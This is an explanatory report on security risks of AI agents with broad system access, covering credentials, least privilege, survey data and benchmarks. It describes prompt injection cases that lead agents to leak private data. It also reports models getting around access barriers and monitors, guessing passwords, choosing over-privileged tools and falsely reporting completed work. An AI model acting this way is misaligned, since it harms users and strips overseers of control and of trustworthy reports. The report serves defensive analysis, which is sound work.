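# Assessing the risk of coding, support and procurement agents with broad system access

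## The three kinds of agent and what they can reach

An AI agent is a language model that chooses its own steps towards a goal and has tools and credentials to carry them out. A language model on its own produces text, but an agent can also run code, look up a customer, send a message or place an order, and it can take many actions in a row from a single instruction. Companies now use agents to write and repair software, answer customers and buy goods, and they give the agents access to source code, customer records and supplier accounts to make them useful.

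An agent's access can do damage if the model makes a mistake or someone misleads it. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, joined the National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom in issuing guidance on adopting agents. The new risks it names include privilege escalation, where an actor gains permissions that nobody meant to give it, and gaps in accountability. A company that deploys an agent therefore has to decide whether to base the breadth of its access on what the agent usually does or on the worst it could do.

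### How an agent differs from an employee and from ordinary software

A tool is an operation the agent can call, such as reading a support ticket, merging code or creating a vendor in the accounts system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a call works. A host program shows the model a list of tools with descriptions. The model writes a structured request for one of them, and the program executes it and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next step. Only the program accesses the database, and it does so with a credential, which is a token, key or password that lets the agent act on a system.

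*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the model. An agent with only the first two kinds can mislead its user, but it cannot delete a file. Tools also vary in how much they can do. A tool for sending one cryptocurrency does only that, whereas a tool that controls a web browser or runs arbitrary code can do almost anything the browser or machine permits.

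*Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide from OpenAI, which sells agents, compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent process invoices. The employee checks the invoice against the purchase order and the vendor record, notices anything odd and decides whether to go ahead or ask someone. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when an invoice falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which tools to use, and adapts when information is missing.

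An employee, conventional software and an agent respond differently to unplanned events. Suppose the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and invoice processing depends on it. The employee sees that renewing means a new contract and refers the decision to a manager. The software has no rule for renewal and stops. The agent may infer that renewal serves its task and try to pay. The vendor could be on the approved list and the amount under the limit, even though nobody has authorised the new contract.

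An agent has some of an employee's freedom to improvise, but it acts at the speed of software. Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security firm NormCyber, warned in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that such a system "doesn't reliably understand the boundaries a human employee would take for granted".

### Permissions, credentials and injected text

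A permission is one allowed operation on one resource, such as writing to one repository (where a team keeps a program's code and its history). An agent's access scope is all the permissions it can exercise, directly or through credentials it can find. For example, if a coding agent can read a folder where a developer left a database password, its access scope may well include the database, even if nobody intended that.

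An agent can also hold a valid credential but lack the authority for what it is about to do with it, as in the subscription renewal. Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether policy allows the particular action.

Least privilege is the principle that an actor should hold only the permissions its job requires. The principle is much older than agents and is simple to apply to a payroll program, whose developers can list every operation in advance. It is harder to apply to an agent, because nobody knows what steps it will take until it takes them.

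Prompt injection happens when an agent follows text in the material it reads as if that text were an instruction. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. Surapani and colleagues describe the result as untrusted content borrowing the authority of the person the agent works for. One of their examples is an email inbox, which the agent is allowed to read but which may contain instructions from an attacker.

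### An ordinary day in each deployment

A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a parser, the part of a program that interprets its input. The agent searches the repository, edits two files, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again. When the tests pass, it opens a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can review before merging it into the main code. Running tests means running code, so the agent needs a machine, and it can often reach whatever that machine can. In OpenAI's version of this example, the repository contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test.

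A support agent starts with a customer's message, such as a complaint that her parcel never came. The agent opens the case, reads her earlier messages and looks up her orders in the CRM (customer relationship management system, the database of customers, cases and sales). It drafts a reply, corrects her address, marks the case as waiting for the courier and moves on to the next case. Some companies also let the agent issue refunds or send the reply without staff review. The agent has to read what strangers write to do its job, so the company cannot simply block outside text.

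A procurement agent might get a request for forty laptops. It collects quotes from suppliers' emails and price lists, compares price and delivery terms, checks the vendor records and the budget, and raises a purchase order, the document that commits the company to buy. Depending on the deployment, it may also register new vendors, match invoices to orders or release payments. The suppliers who write the quotes all have a financial interest in what the agent concludes from them.

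| Agent | What it reads | What it changes | Who can put text in front of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Source code, bug reports, test output, documentation, outside packages | Files, tests, configuration, pull requests; sometimes the main code or live systems | Colleagues, outside contributors, anyone who can file a bug report, authors of outside packages |
| Support | Customer messages and attachments, case history, account and order records | Case notes, contact details, account status, outgoing messages; sometimes refunds | Any customer, anyone posing as a customer, staff who write case notes |
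| Procurement | Purchase requests, quotes, contracts, invoices, vendor records | Purchase orders, vendor records; sometimes payments | Suppliers and would-be suppliers, anyone who can email an invoice, staff who file requests |

The access marked "sometimes" in the third column makes most of the difference between a mild deployment and a dangerous one. Two companies can both say that their agent "has access to the ticket system" when one agent can only search tickets and the other can administer the system. OpenAI similarly warns that approving a familiar service does not mean approving every action it exposes.

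### How many companies use them

Official statistics mostly count AI of every kind, so they provide little more than an upper limit on the number of firms with agents. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 19.8% of US businesses, and 37% of those with at least 250 employees, reported using AI in the period ending 3 May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, gives 18% of firms for the winter before, or 32% when weighted by employment. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* counts agents separately. It found that 16% of businesses used AI and 7% of those used agents, or about 1% of all businesses. The report attributes the low share to the technology's newness, so it has probably risen since.

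Surveys of larger companies produce very different results from the government figures. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, meaning that it had gone beyond experiments and pilots, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and its respondents are not a random sample of firms, which partly explains the difference.

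The McKinsey breakdown by function comes closest to the three deployments here. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 10% of respondents said they were scaling agents in software engineering, 9% in service operations and 5% in supply chain or inventory management. None of these categories matches exactly, since "service operations" includes more than customer support and procurement is only part of supply chain work. A separate question in the same survey found about two in ten organisations scaling coding agents, double the software engineering figure. McKinsey asked the function questions only of people whose organisations regularly used AI in that function, then recalculated the answers over the whole sample. Each of these percentages is only a rough guide.

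Traces in public code are better evidence of coding agent use than surveys, because they do not depend on self-reporting. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,794 projects created after August 2025 on GitHub, the largest host for shared code. It found configuration files used by coding agents, or changes naming an agent as author or co-author, in 72% to 76% of these projects, compared with 26% to 33% of older ones. The group's earlier study, *Agentic Much?* (2026), had found such traces in 22% to 29% of 128,018 projects. The newer sample excludes projects with fewer than 100 recorded changes or fewer than 10 stars from users, and many of its projects are themselves about AI agents, so it represents keen developers better than organisations such as banks. A trace also shows only that somebody used an agent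 on the project, not what else the agent could reach.

Software is the largest category in every usage measure. Stein catalogued 177,436 publicly available agent tools for the UK AI Security Institute and found that software accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. Tools that change things rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026, although Stein measured use by downloads and could not see whether anyone then called the tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), based on the company's records of its own customers, attributes nearly half of all tool calls to software engineering and no more than a few percent each to customer service, sales and finance. Companies have much more experience with coding agents than with support or procurement agents, so there is little evidence on the latter two.

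How closely people watch these agents is less certain. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on a survey of 306 practitioners and interviews with 20 deployment teams. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) reports that 68% of the agents in that study ran for at most ten steps before a human had to step in, but that was in 2025, with weaker models. In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) reports on an August 2026 VentureBeat survey of organisations with autonomous agents. In that survey, 56% said they already let some changes go live without human review, relying on automated checks, or were building systems to allow this within a year. The figure was 75% in July. The question combines organisations that already do this with those that plan to, and the 19-point fall in one month may owe as much to who answered as to changes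 in practice or plans.

### Measuring what an agent could do

OpenAI proposes three measures for comparing deployments. The reachable surface is the data, systems, actions and destinations an agent can get to. Even a support agent that only summarises cases and drafts replies has a broad reachable surface, because it can read sensitive records and prepare a message to an outsider. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with the enforced controls in place. Requiring a person to approve each reply limits what the support agent can send, but the agent has still read the records and might disclose them by another permitted route. The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. For a coding agent, that could be a harmful pull request waiting for review if it can only propose changes, or a broken live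 system if it can also merge and deploy them.

OpenAI attaches no scale or formula to any of these, and expressing them in money takes a separate calculation. They do draw attention to what an agent is able to do, which its daily record may never show. That record tends to look mild. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, Anthropic found that 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model, Claude, made these classifications, and it saw each call in isolation. If they are correct, the sample still contains about 8,000 irreversible actions.

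There is still a real case for judging agents by their record. Narrow access also blocks legitimate work, and OpenAI warns that controls which get in the way of ordinary tasks can drive staff to unsupervised tools. Companies already accept a similar risk with employees, who could usually do far more harm than they ever do, and rely on their judgement. The question hardly comes up with conventional software, because a program that works as designed does much the same thing every time. Agents don't fit either case well. An agent's past behaviour is a fair guide to how often it will make mistakes in familiar conditions, but a much poorer guide to the risk from prompt injection, because whoever writes the injected text can search for the rare case that does the most harm.

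## How agents come to hold more access than their tasks need

The harm an agent could do depends heavily on the credentials a company gives it. Most systems that issue these credentials are older than agents and were designed for employees and conventional software. A company that connects an agent therefore chooses among credentials that tend to grant more access than the agent's task needs.

### Five ways an agent gets access

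The quickest way to connect an agent is to let it act under a user's own login. The agent then has all the user's permissions, including those the user never uses. For example, a sales manager might ask an agent to tidy her contact list when her account can also delete customer records and export the whole database. The logs may list both her changes and the agent's under her name, which makes mistakes hard to trace.

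Many companies give agents a shared service account, which belongs to software rather than to a person and which several programs may use to log in. Its permissions have to cover the needs of every program that uses it, so each program has more access than it needs. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, gives an example in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, where a tool meant to read one user's documents connects through a privileged account that can open everyone's. A support agent with an account like that can open any customer's records while it deals with one of them, and unless the tool filters the records, only the model's own behaviour prevents this.

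A company can also give the agent its own identity, which makes its actions easier to trace and lets an administrator switch the agent off without locking out an employee. But someone still has to choose permissions for all the tasks the agent might get. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) point out in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that a set of permissions large enough for every task will often exceed what any one task requires.

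OAuth is a standard that lets a user authorise an application to act on her account without giving it her password. She sees a screen listing the scopes, or permissions, that the application requests, such as reading or sending mail, and accepts them. The service decides how finely to divide the scopes and the developer decides which to request, so she often has to accept them all or do without the agent. An agent that summarises email only needs to read it, but its developer may also have requested permission to send it. This permission often becomes standing access, meaning it stays in force whether or not the current task needs it.

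An agent can also pick up access that nobody decided to give it, for example by finding the database password left in a folder. Developers leave such credentials in configuration files, scripts and old projects, and an administrator who reviews the agent's official permissions won't see them. These credentials also tend to last. Help Net Security's *AI deployments are stretching enterprise security to its limits* (2026), reporting on a survey by the security vendor NetFoundry, describes fixed credentials that stay active for long periods and accumulate excessive permissions.

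Companies run agents under a mix of identities. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports an online survey of 228 IT and security professionals from January 2026. Of these, 52% said their organisations used workload identities (identities issued to software) for agents, 43% said they used shared service accounts and 31% said they let agents operate under human identities. In addition, 74% said agents often received more access than necessary. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped the Alliance, an industry non-profit, to write the questions.

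### One GitHub token

Parkinson and colleagues consider a coding assistant that connects to GitHub through GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to discover and call tools. The user gives the assistant a classic personal access token, which works much like a password, with the "repo" scope selected.

The user then asks for a summary of the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository. The agent needs two read-only tools on that repository, but the token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. Parkinson and colleagues took these counts from the server version that GitHub released on 25 August 2026, so they will change as GitHub adds or removes tools.

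The excess access grows with the number of repositories. The paper also considers a hypothetical user with access to 50 of them. If every tool worked on every repository, the token would allow about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, including 800 that could change something, while the summary needs only two combinations.

Anyone can file an issue on a public repository, so the agent reads text from strangers while it holds all this access. Parkinson and colleagues cite an attack that Milanta and Beurer-Kellner reported in 2025, in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, and one that allowed the agent only to read the public repository would have prevented the attack.

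The narrow token doesn't cover the next task. If the user now asks the agent to fix a failing build, it needs write access to the code, and the task after that may involve another repository. She could make a new token each time, but people understandably choose to make one broad token and forget about it.

Parkinson and colleagues observe that agent tool interfaces rarely show the model how much authority each possible action needs. They cite an experiment by Yang and colleagues (2026), who gave 11 models 544 scenarios in which a tool with fewer privileges would have been enough. An employee may never notice most of her permissions, but six of the models chose the more powerful tool in over 30% of cases without any attacker prompting them.

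### Excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy

OWASP calls this problem excessive agency and defines it as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a model produces unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever the cause. The vulnerability lies in how a company has set up the agent, so a better model can make damage less likely without removing the vulnerability.

OWASP traces excessive agency to three causes:

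- Excessive functionality means the agent has tools that its job doesn't require. A developer who wants an agent to read documents may install an outside extension that can also modify and delete them. A tool from an early trial may also stay connected after the developers have stopped using it.
- Excessive permissions means that the identity behind a tool can do too much in the system it connects to. A tool that only reads from a database might log in with an account that can also insert, update and delete records.
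- Excessive autonomy means that the agent can carry out high-impact actions without anyone confirming them, such as deleting a user's documents.

One of OWASP's examples combines excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. An assistant summarises a person's incoming mail through an extension that can also send messages. An attacker sends that person an email containing instructions for the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. The developer could have prevented this by choosing an extension that only reads mail, requesting a read-only OAuth scope, or requiring the user to press "send" on every message.

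Limiting the credential to a read-only scope is a stronger fix than taking a tool off the agent's list. Removing the tool leaves the credential as powerful as before, and a coding agent that can run commands may find the credential and use it without the tool. A read-only scope would still apply, because the mail service enforces it. OWASP therefore recommends checking permissions in the system that receives the request rather than leaving the decision to the model.

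OWASP's 2026 list ranks excessive agency third among the risks of language model applications, up from sixth. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* attributes the change to practitioners' views, so the higher ranking is better evidence of growing concern than of growing losses.

### Why convenience wins

Some of the excess comes from systems that offer permissions only in large bundles. Salesforce, a widely used CRM, recommends that companies give each user a minimal profile and add small sets of permissions for particular roles. *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), by the data security vendor Cyera, reports that companies consistently rely instead on large profiles that grow over the years. Cyera also found many accounts with a permission that overrides every other limit, either "View All Data", which opens every record,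 or "Modify All Data", which allows changes and deletions everywhere. A support agent that takes over an account with "Modify All Data" can rewrite the whole customer database. Most organisations in the analysis gave administrator rights to about 5% of users, but several gave them to nearly 30%.

Granting an agent too little access also causes more immediate trouble for the person who sets it than granting too much. If the agent lacks a permission it needs, the task stops, the user complains and someone has to fix it that day. An unused permission does no harm until something goes wrong, and the loss may then fall on another department or on customers. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) describes the result for human users, whose organisations grant them access to unblock a project or run a report and then never revoke it.

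Letting employees keep more access than they needed was often reasonable, because people work slowly, use judgement and want to keep their jobs. Graham Neray, chief executive of Oso, which sells software for managing permissions, argues in *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are* that companies tolerated the excess because cleaning it up cost more than it seemed worth. A company that copies an employee's permissions to an agent copies the excess too, but can't count on the agent to show the same restraint.

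In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara of the security vendor Illumio says it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt a workflow that has just become useful. Organisations therefore often plan to restrict the agent's access once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". In the meantime, other work may come to depend on the agent, and nobody can be sure which permissions are safe to remove.

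Someone also has to be responsible for removing access. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 28% of respondents said the security team led on agents' identity and access, 21% said development or engineering, and 19% said IT. Only 9% named the team that manages identity and access for the rest of the organization. A developer who connects an agent and then changes jobs may leave behind a working credential that no remaining employee knows about.

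### What companies say about their agents' access

Surveys suggest that many security leaders believe their agents have the right amount of access even where their own procedures make that unlikely. Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications and agents, had the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) survey 202 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports in its headline that 94% trust that their agents don't have too much access, while 33% "actually enforce it".

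The wording of the answers makes the contrast less stark. TechInformed reports that 94% of respondents were "very or somewhat confident" that their agents did not have more access than needed, a figure that combines strong and mild confidence. 33% said that new agents received only the access required for their task, and another 38% said they used broad standing access with periodic reviews. Even so, at least 61% of respondents must have expressed confidence without choosing the least-privilege answer.

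Some of those people may have given consistent answers, because the owner of an agent that handles many kinds of task can believe it needs every permission it has, though no single task needs them all. The sample also included organisations that were only evaluating agents, whose answers may describe plans. About half the respondents came from organisations with 1,000 to 2,499 employees and 71% from organisations headquartered in North America, so the figures are a poor guide to small firms or other regions.

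In a survey published in October 2026 and reported by Zorz, 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers said their AI could now decide and act on matters that had needed a person's approval the year before, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. About a quarter said an agent had connected to a system without security approval, and similar shares reported agents accessing data they shouldn't have or starting actions nobody had approved.

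Zorz also notes that most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. However, when respondents named their two main controls, about a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, which made it the least common answer. Since each person could name only two, some of the others may well define permissions but rank other controls higher. The answers show which controls security leaders rely on most, but not how many have written no limits at all.

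### Permissions and agents that nobody uses

Records of what accounts do are better evidence of excess access than opinions. Oso and Cyera analysed 3.6 billion permissions belonging to 2.4 million workers over 90 days and reported that 96% of them went unused. The study covered human workers, so its finding applies to agents only where they inherit people's access.

Oso and Cyera explain the 96% differently. Oso writes that workers used 4% of the permissions they held. Cyera writes that only 4 in 100 workers took any action in most applications, and that those who did used 17% of their permissions. If Cyera is right and all workers hold a similar number of permissions, only about 0.7% of all permissions were used (4% of 17%). The active workers would have to hold nearly a quarter of all permissions for that share to reach 4%. The 96% may therefore confuse the share of workers who were inactive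 with the share of permissions that went unused.

The 17% figure is more useful for agents because people mostly connect them to applications they already use. An agent that inherits an active worker's account would, on average, receive about six times as many permissions as the worker used in three months. This understates the excess in one respect, because Oso counts a permission as used if the worker exercises it even once. Someone who is allowed to read 500 sales records and opens one is counted as having used the whole permission. Counted by record, workers accessed 9% of the sensitive data they could reach.

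Both companies sell products that address this problem, and Oso says the data come from organisations that already invest in managing access. But independent research has found the same problem. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Koishybayev and colleagues, which found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs such as running tests) had more privileges than they needed. Excess access was therefore common in software before companies began to deploy agents.

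Data on agents themselves are scarcer. Arrakis Security, another vendor, examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days. Some of those may only do quarterly jobs, so the 44% that had not run in 180 days is a safer estimate of the share of agents that companies have abandoned. All of these idle agents kept their credentials and connections.

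In the Arrakis data, 19% of all agents had keys or tokens in their configuration that never expired. About a quarter of the dormant agents would start in response to an unsigned request from outside the organisation, so a stranger with the right web address could start one with its old access. Tal Baron, Arrakis's chief executive, says that "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it". Arrakis's customers are not a random sample, and some may have hired the firm because they already suspected a problem.

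According to TechInformed, when EMA asked what had happened to most of the pilots that did not reach production, 19% of respondents said they had been paused indefinitely and 12% said they had been discontinued or abandoned. Cequence writes that 31% of agent pilots have been paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned, and that many left live credentials behind. However, the 31% is a share of respondents, not of pilots, and EMA's question did not ask about leftover credentials.

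### Whether excess access causes more incidents

Teleport (2026), which sells identity and access software, reports that 76% of organisations with over-privileged AI systems had incidents, against 17% of those that limited AI to the privileges needed for the task. Eleven Market Research interviewed 205 senior infrastructure and security leaders for Teleport in December 2025. In *2026 Research*, a post on Teleport's blog, Pitts (2026) concludes that least privilege "can reduce AI-related incident rates by up to 4.5x".

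The incident rates of 76% for the over-privileged group and 17% for the rest almost certainly include suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones. Pitts reports that 35% of respondents had confirmed an AI-related incident and another 24% suspected one, a total of 59%. He also reports that 70% said AI systems had more access than a human in the same role would get. If those respondents form the over-privileged group, the two rates average 58% across the sample, which is close to 59% and far above 35%.

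If this reconstruction is right, the survey also defined excess loosely. Most organisations in the over-privileged group said only that AI had "slightly" more access than a human would, and these organisations made up 51% of the whole sample. The other group would contain about 60 organisations, and about ten of them reported an incident. These numbers are small, but a gap of 59 percentage points is too wide for chance alone to explain.

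Other explanations are harder to rule out. A company that uses AI for more of its work will probably give it more access and also have more opportunities for something to go wrong. People who have just dealt with an incident may decide in hindsight that the system had too much access, whereas people who haven't had one have had no reason to review the system's access. The same respondent gave both answers, and nobody checked either against the company's records.

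Teleport's own data show why it is risky to infer cause from these figures. Organisations that were confident in their AI deployments had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest, but confidence itself is unlikely to be the cause. Pitts suggests that confident organisations are more likely to have deployed complex workflows that they haven't yet secured. That is plausible, and the same difference between heavy and light users could account for much of the gap in incident rates between broad and narrow access.

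The survey also covers more than agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*, Teleport's definition of AI in infrastructure included compliance automation, incident detection and ChatOps, the practice of running technical operations through a chat program. To estimate the effect of access on incidents, someone would have to narrow access for some agents but not for similar ones doing the same work, then count confirmed incidents in both groups. The survey can't establish that the effect is anywhere near 4.5-fold, but there is still good reason to expect narrower access to help, because an agent can't misuse a permission it has no way to obtain.

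### The case for broad access

Broad access is often a sensible response to uncertainty about the task. A developer who asks an agent to fix a failing build doesn't know whether the fault lies in the code, the configuration or another repository, and the agent has to find out. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of the access a task needs can be too narrow as well as too broad. Each missing permission causes a delay or a request for approval, and people who get many requests tend to approve them without much thought.

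Companies also report benefits from AI. In Teleport's survey, 66% of respondents said AI had improved incident investigation times, and 65% reported better engineering output. Most respondents also said their AI systems had more access than a human would get. The survey doesn't show whether narrower access would have reduced the benefits, but a manager who has seen them will want a good reason to risk losing them by restricting access.

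Security measures slow projects down. 24x7 Magazine's *Cybersecurity Concerns Slow AI Agent Adoption, Report Finds* covers a survey by Apono, which sells access management. In it, 98% of cybersecurity respondents said that security and data concerns had slowed deployments of agents and other autonomous systems, added review steps or reduced their scope. A high figure was to be expected, because the answer combines three different effects. Still, it suggests that companies sometimes choose security over convenience, even when this delays or narrows their projects.

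An unused permission is not always a mistake. Ninety days of records can miss work such as preparing the annual accounts, making a rare emergency repair or covering for a colleague on leave. A company that removed every permission its staff or agents had not used that quarter would disrupt some of this work, probably at a bad time. Some excess access is also nearly harmless, such as permission to read public documentation or to change a test system that holds no real data and can be rebuilt in minutes.

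These arguments justify giving an agent varied access, but they support standing access much less well. A developer's agent may need to write to ten repositories in a month but need each one for only an hour. A company can grant access for that hour and then withdraw it if doing so doesn't cost too much or interrupt the work too often. An agent that has not run for six months needs no access unless someone can name a job it is still expected to do.

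## How an agent can misuse the access it holds

An agent can cause harm with its access by making a mistake, overstepping its instructions to finish its task, or being steered by text it reads. These causes are hard to tell apart afterwards because all three can lead to the same action on the same system.

### One wrong change, three causes

A support agent that is allowed to update contact details in the CRM could put a stranger's email address on a customer's account. Password resets would then go to the stranger, who may be able to take over the account.

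An agent could misuse its access through a simple mistake. For example, a customer named Maria Lopez writes to say she has a new email address. The agent searches the CRM, finds two people with that name, picks the one with the more recent order and updates the wrong record.

An agent can also overstep while handling an ordinary request. A man asks a support agent to change the address on an account. The agent's instructions include a company policy requiring an identity check first, but the checking service returns an error. The agent also has an administrator's tool that can update records without the check. It breaks the policy and uses this tool because that is the quickest way to close the case, and the man turns out not to own the account.

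In steering, an attacker sends a complaint that contains text meant for the agent. The agent follows the text as if the company had written it and changes another customer's email address to one the attacker controls. The attacker doesn't need a CRM password because the agent is already logged in.

### Why a valid credential hides the cause

The CRM's log looks much the same in each case. It shows the agent's account, the record number and a successful update to a contact. Before making the change, the CRM checks that the credential is genuine and that its permissions cover the operation. It has no information about what the customer asked for or what the agent had just read.

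Security teams often notice a stolen password because someone uses it from an unfamiliar machine or at an odd hour. These signs are missing when an attacker steers an agent, because the agent still uses its usual machine and login and acts in the middle of its usual work.

The agent's transcript is more useful than the log because it contains the messages the agent read and often some of its reasoning, but it takes time to read and can mislead. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes a near-final version that used a command to open a web page although its instructions forbade this. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the rule but argued that it did not apply, and it did not tell the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating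 information in its reasoning. Astra could also sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors, though mostly in tests where it was instructed to try.

### Plain mistakes

OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace applications for email, messaging, project management and sales. The testers made the instructions ambiguous, the resources similar and the permissions complex, but left a safe way to complete every task. GPT-5.6 Sol produced an unintended outcome 18.8% of the time, compared with 3.4% for Astra. Unauthorised transactions were the most common kind, at 38.0% for Sol and 6.8% for Astra. Destructive actions were much rarer, at 2.9% for Sol and zero for Astra.

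These rates are higher than a company should expect in ordinary work, because OpenAI designed the tests to provoke failures. They also include both mistakes and overstepping, because the tests score what happened, not why. By default, OpenAI gives its deployed agents a policy that lists when to stop and ask the user. With this policy, Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell to 7.4% and Astra's to 4.3%. The policy did not reduce Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it.

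A mistake does more damage when the agent reports that all went well. Anthropic reviewed Opus 5's behaviour in training and found some cases where the model made up the output of work it had not done. In coding tasks that OpenAI chose to elicit false reports, such as claims to have completed an action or checked a result, Sol made such reports four times as often as Astra. Staff who read only the agent's summary may not learn of an error until a customer or supplier complains.

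### Choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs

The most detailed measurements of overstepping come from ToolPrivBench, the test of 11 models that Parkinson and colleagues cite. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built it from 544 simulated scenarios, each with one task and six tools, three with low privileges and three with high. Any of the six could complete the task alone. To answer a question about a calendar, for example, an agent might choose between a tool that reads the calendar and one that also opens email and files.

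Yang and colleagues call an agent's choice of tool over-privileged if a less privileged tool would be sufficient and the agent has not yet ruled it out. In the test, any low-privilege tool the agent has not tried counts as not ruled out. An agent can therefore fail by choosing a powerful tool immediately, or by switching to one too early after trying one or two weak tools.

The high-privilege tools exceed what the task requires in five ways. They use administrator rights in 139 scenarios and skip a safety check in 116. In another 99 they involve more users or systems than necessary, in 99 they expose more data than necessary, and in 91 they make a lasting change where a temporary one would do.

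The tests depend on the weak tools being able to complete their tasks. Yang and colleagues used two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 (one of the 11 models tested), to check this, and kept only the tools that both rated sufficient. Two people with experience in AI safety then reviewed every remaining scenario, and a third helped settle disagreements.

Each run lasted up to five turns. When the agent called a low-privilege tool, the simulation could return a temporary fault unrelated to permissions, such as a connection error. The agent could then try again, switch to another tool or stop.

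Six of the 11 models used a high-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rates were 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, both small models that anyone can download and run. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. A model that picked untried tools at random would reach a high-privilege tool before exhausting the low-privilege ones in 95% of scenarios, so even the worst models did better than chance.

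GPT-5.2 overstepped much more often after tools failed. In 53 cases, just under 10% of the scenarios, it chose a powerful tool while a low-privilege one was still available. It did so immediately in only five cases, after one low-privilege tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35. A test in which every tool worked would have found only the five immediate cases.

The most common kind of excess also varied by model. For most, it was using administrator rights or skipping a safety check. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was making a lasting change where a temporary one would do, which they did in 16.5% and 6.6% of the relevant scenarios, respectively. A company might easily miss this, since the task succeeds and nothing breaks at the time.

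### What injected failures can show

The simulation provides good evidence that agents did not need the powerful tools they chose, because any of the six tools could do the job. The agents were also authorised to use all six, so an ordinary permission check would have allowed every bad choice in the test. Yang and colleagues reduced the problem with further training but did not eliminate it.

The results are much weaker as a forecast of what happens inside a company. The tools were imaginary, so using an administrator's tool had no consequences. Real agents may have dozens of tools that only partly overlap, and their tasks can last for hours rather than five turns. The study also injected faults far more often than they would occur in a well-run system. Yang and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Several of the models they tested now have successors.

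Some switches to a powerful tool may also not have been failures of judgement. An engineer who finds two connections dead might reasonably suspect that the third will fail too and use her administrator account. The definition counts any switch made before the agent has tried every narrow option, which is a stricter standard than most companies apply to their staff. I would still be less forgiving with an agent, because it may repeat the same choice across thousands of tasks before anyone notices.

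### Overstepping in newer models

OpenAI began its tests of Sol and Astra at the point where the agent had just met a barrier, such as an access-denied message. With the models set to reason for as long as possible, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI notes that most of these situations were low-stakes and that it had switched off other controls that might have stopped the agents. In another test, a second model had just rejected the agent's command as unsafe. Sol tried to get around the rejection in 5% of runs, mostly by sending a similar command, and Astra never did.

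The rates recorded in everyday use are far lower. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5 and earlier versions of it, along with some test runs, and found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of responses. In a rarer type of incident, an earlier version lost its login to a service during a test and guessed common passwords to get back in.

The two sets of figures are compatible. OpenAI counted only runs in which the agent had already hit a barrier, whereas Anthropic counted all monitored responses, most of which probably involved no barrier. A company whose agents often run into missing permissions or broken tools should expect a higher rate of overstepping than Anthropic reported.

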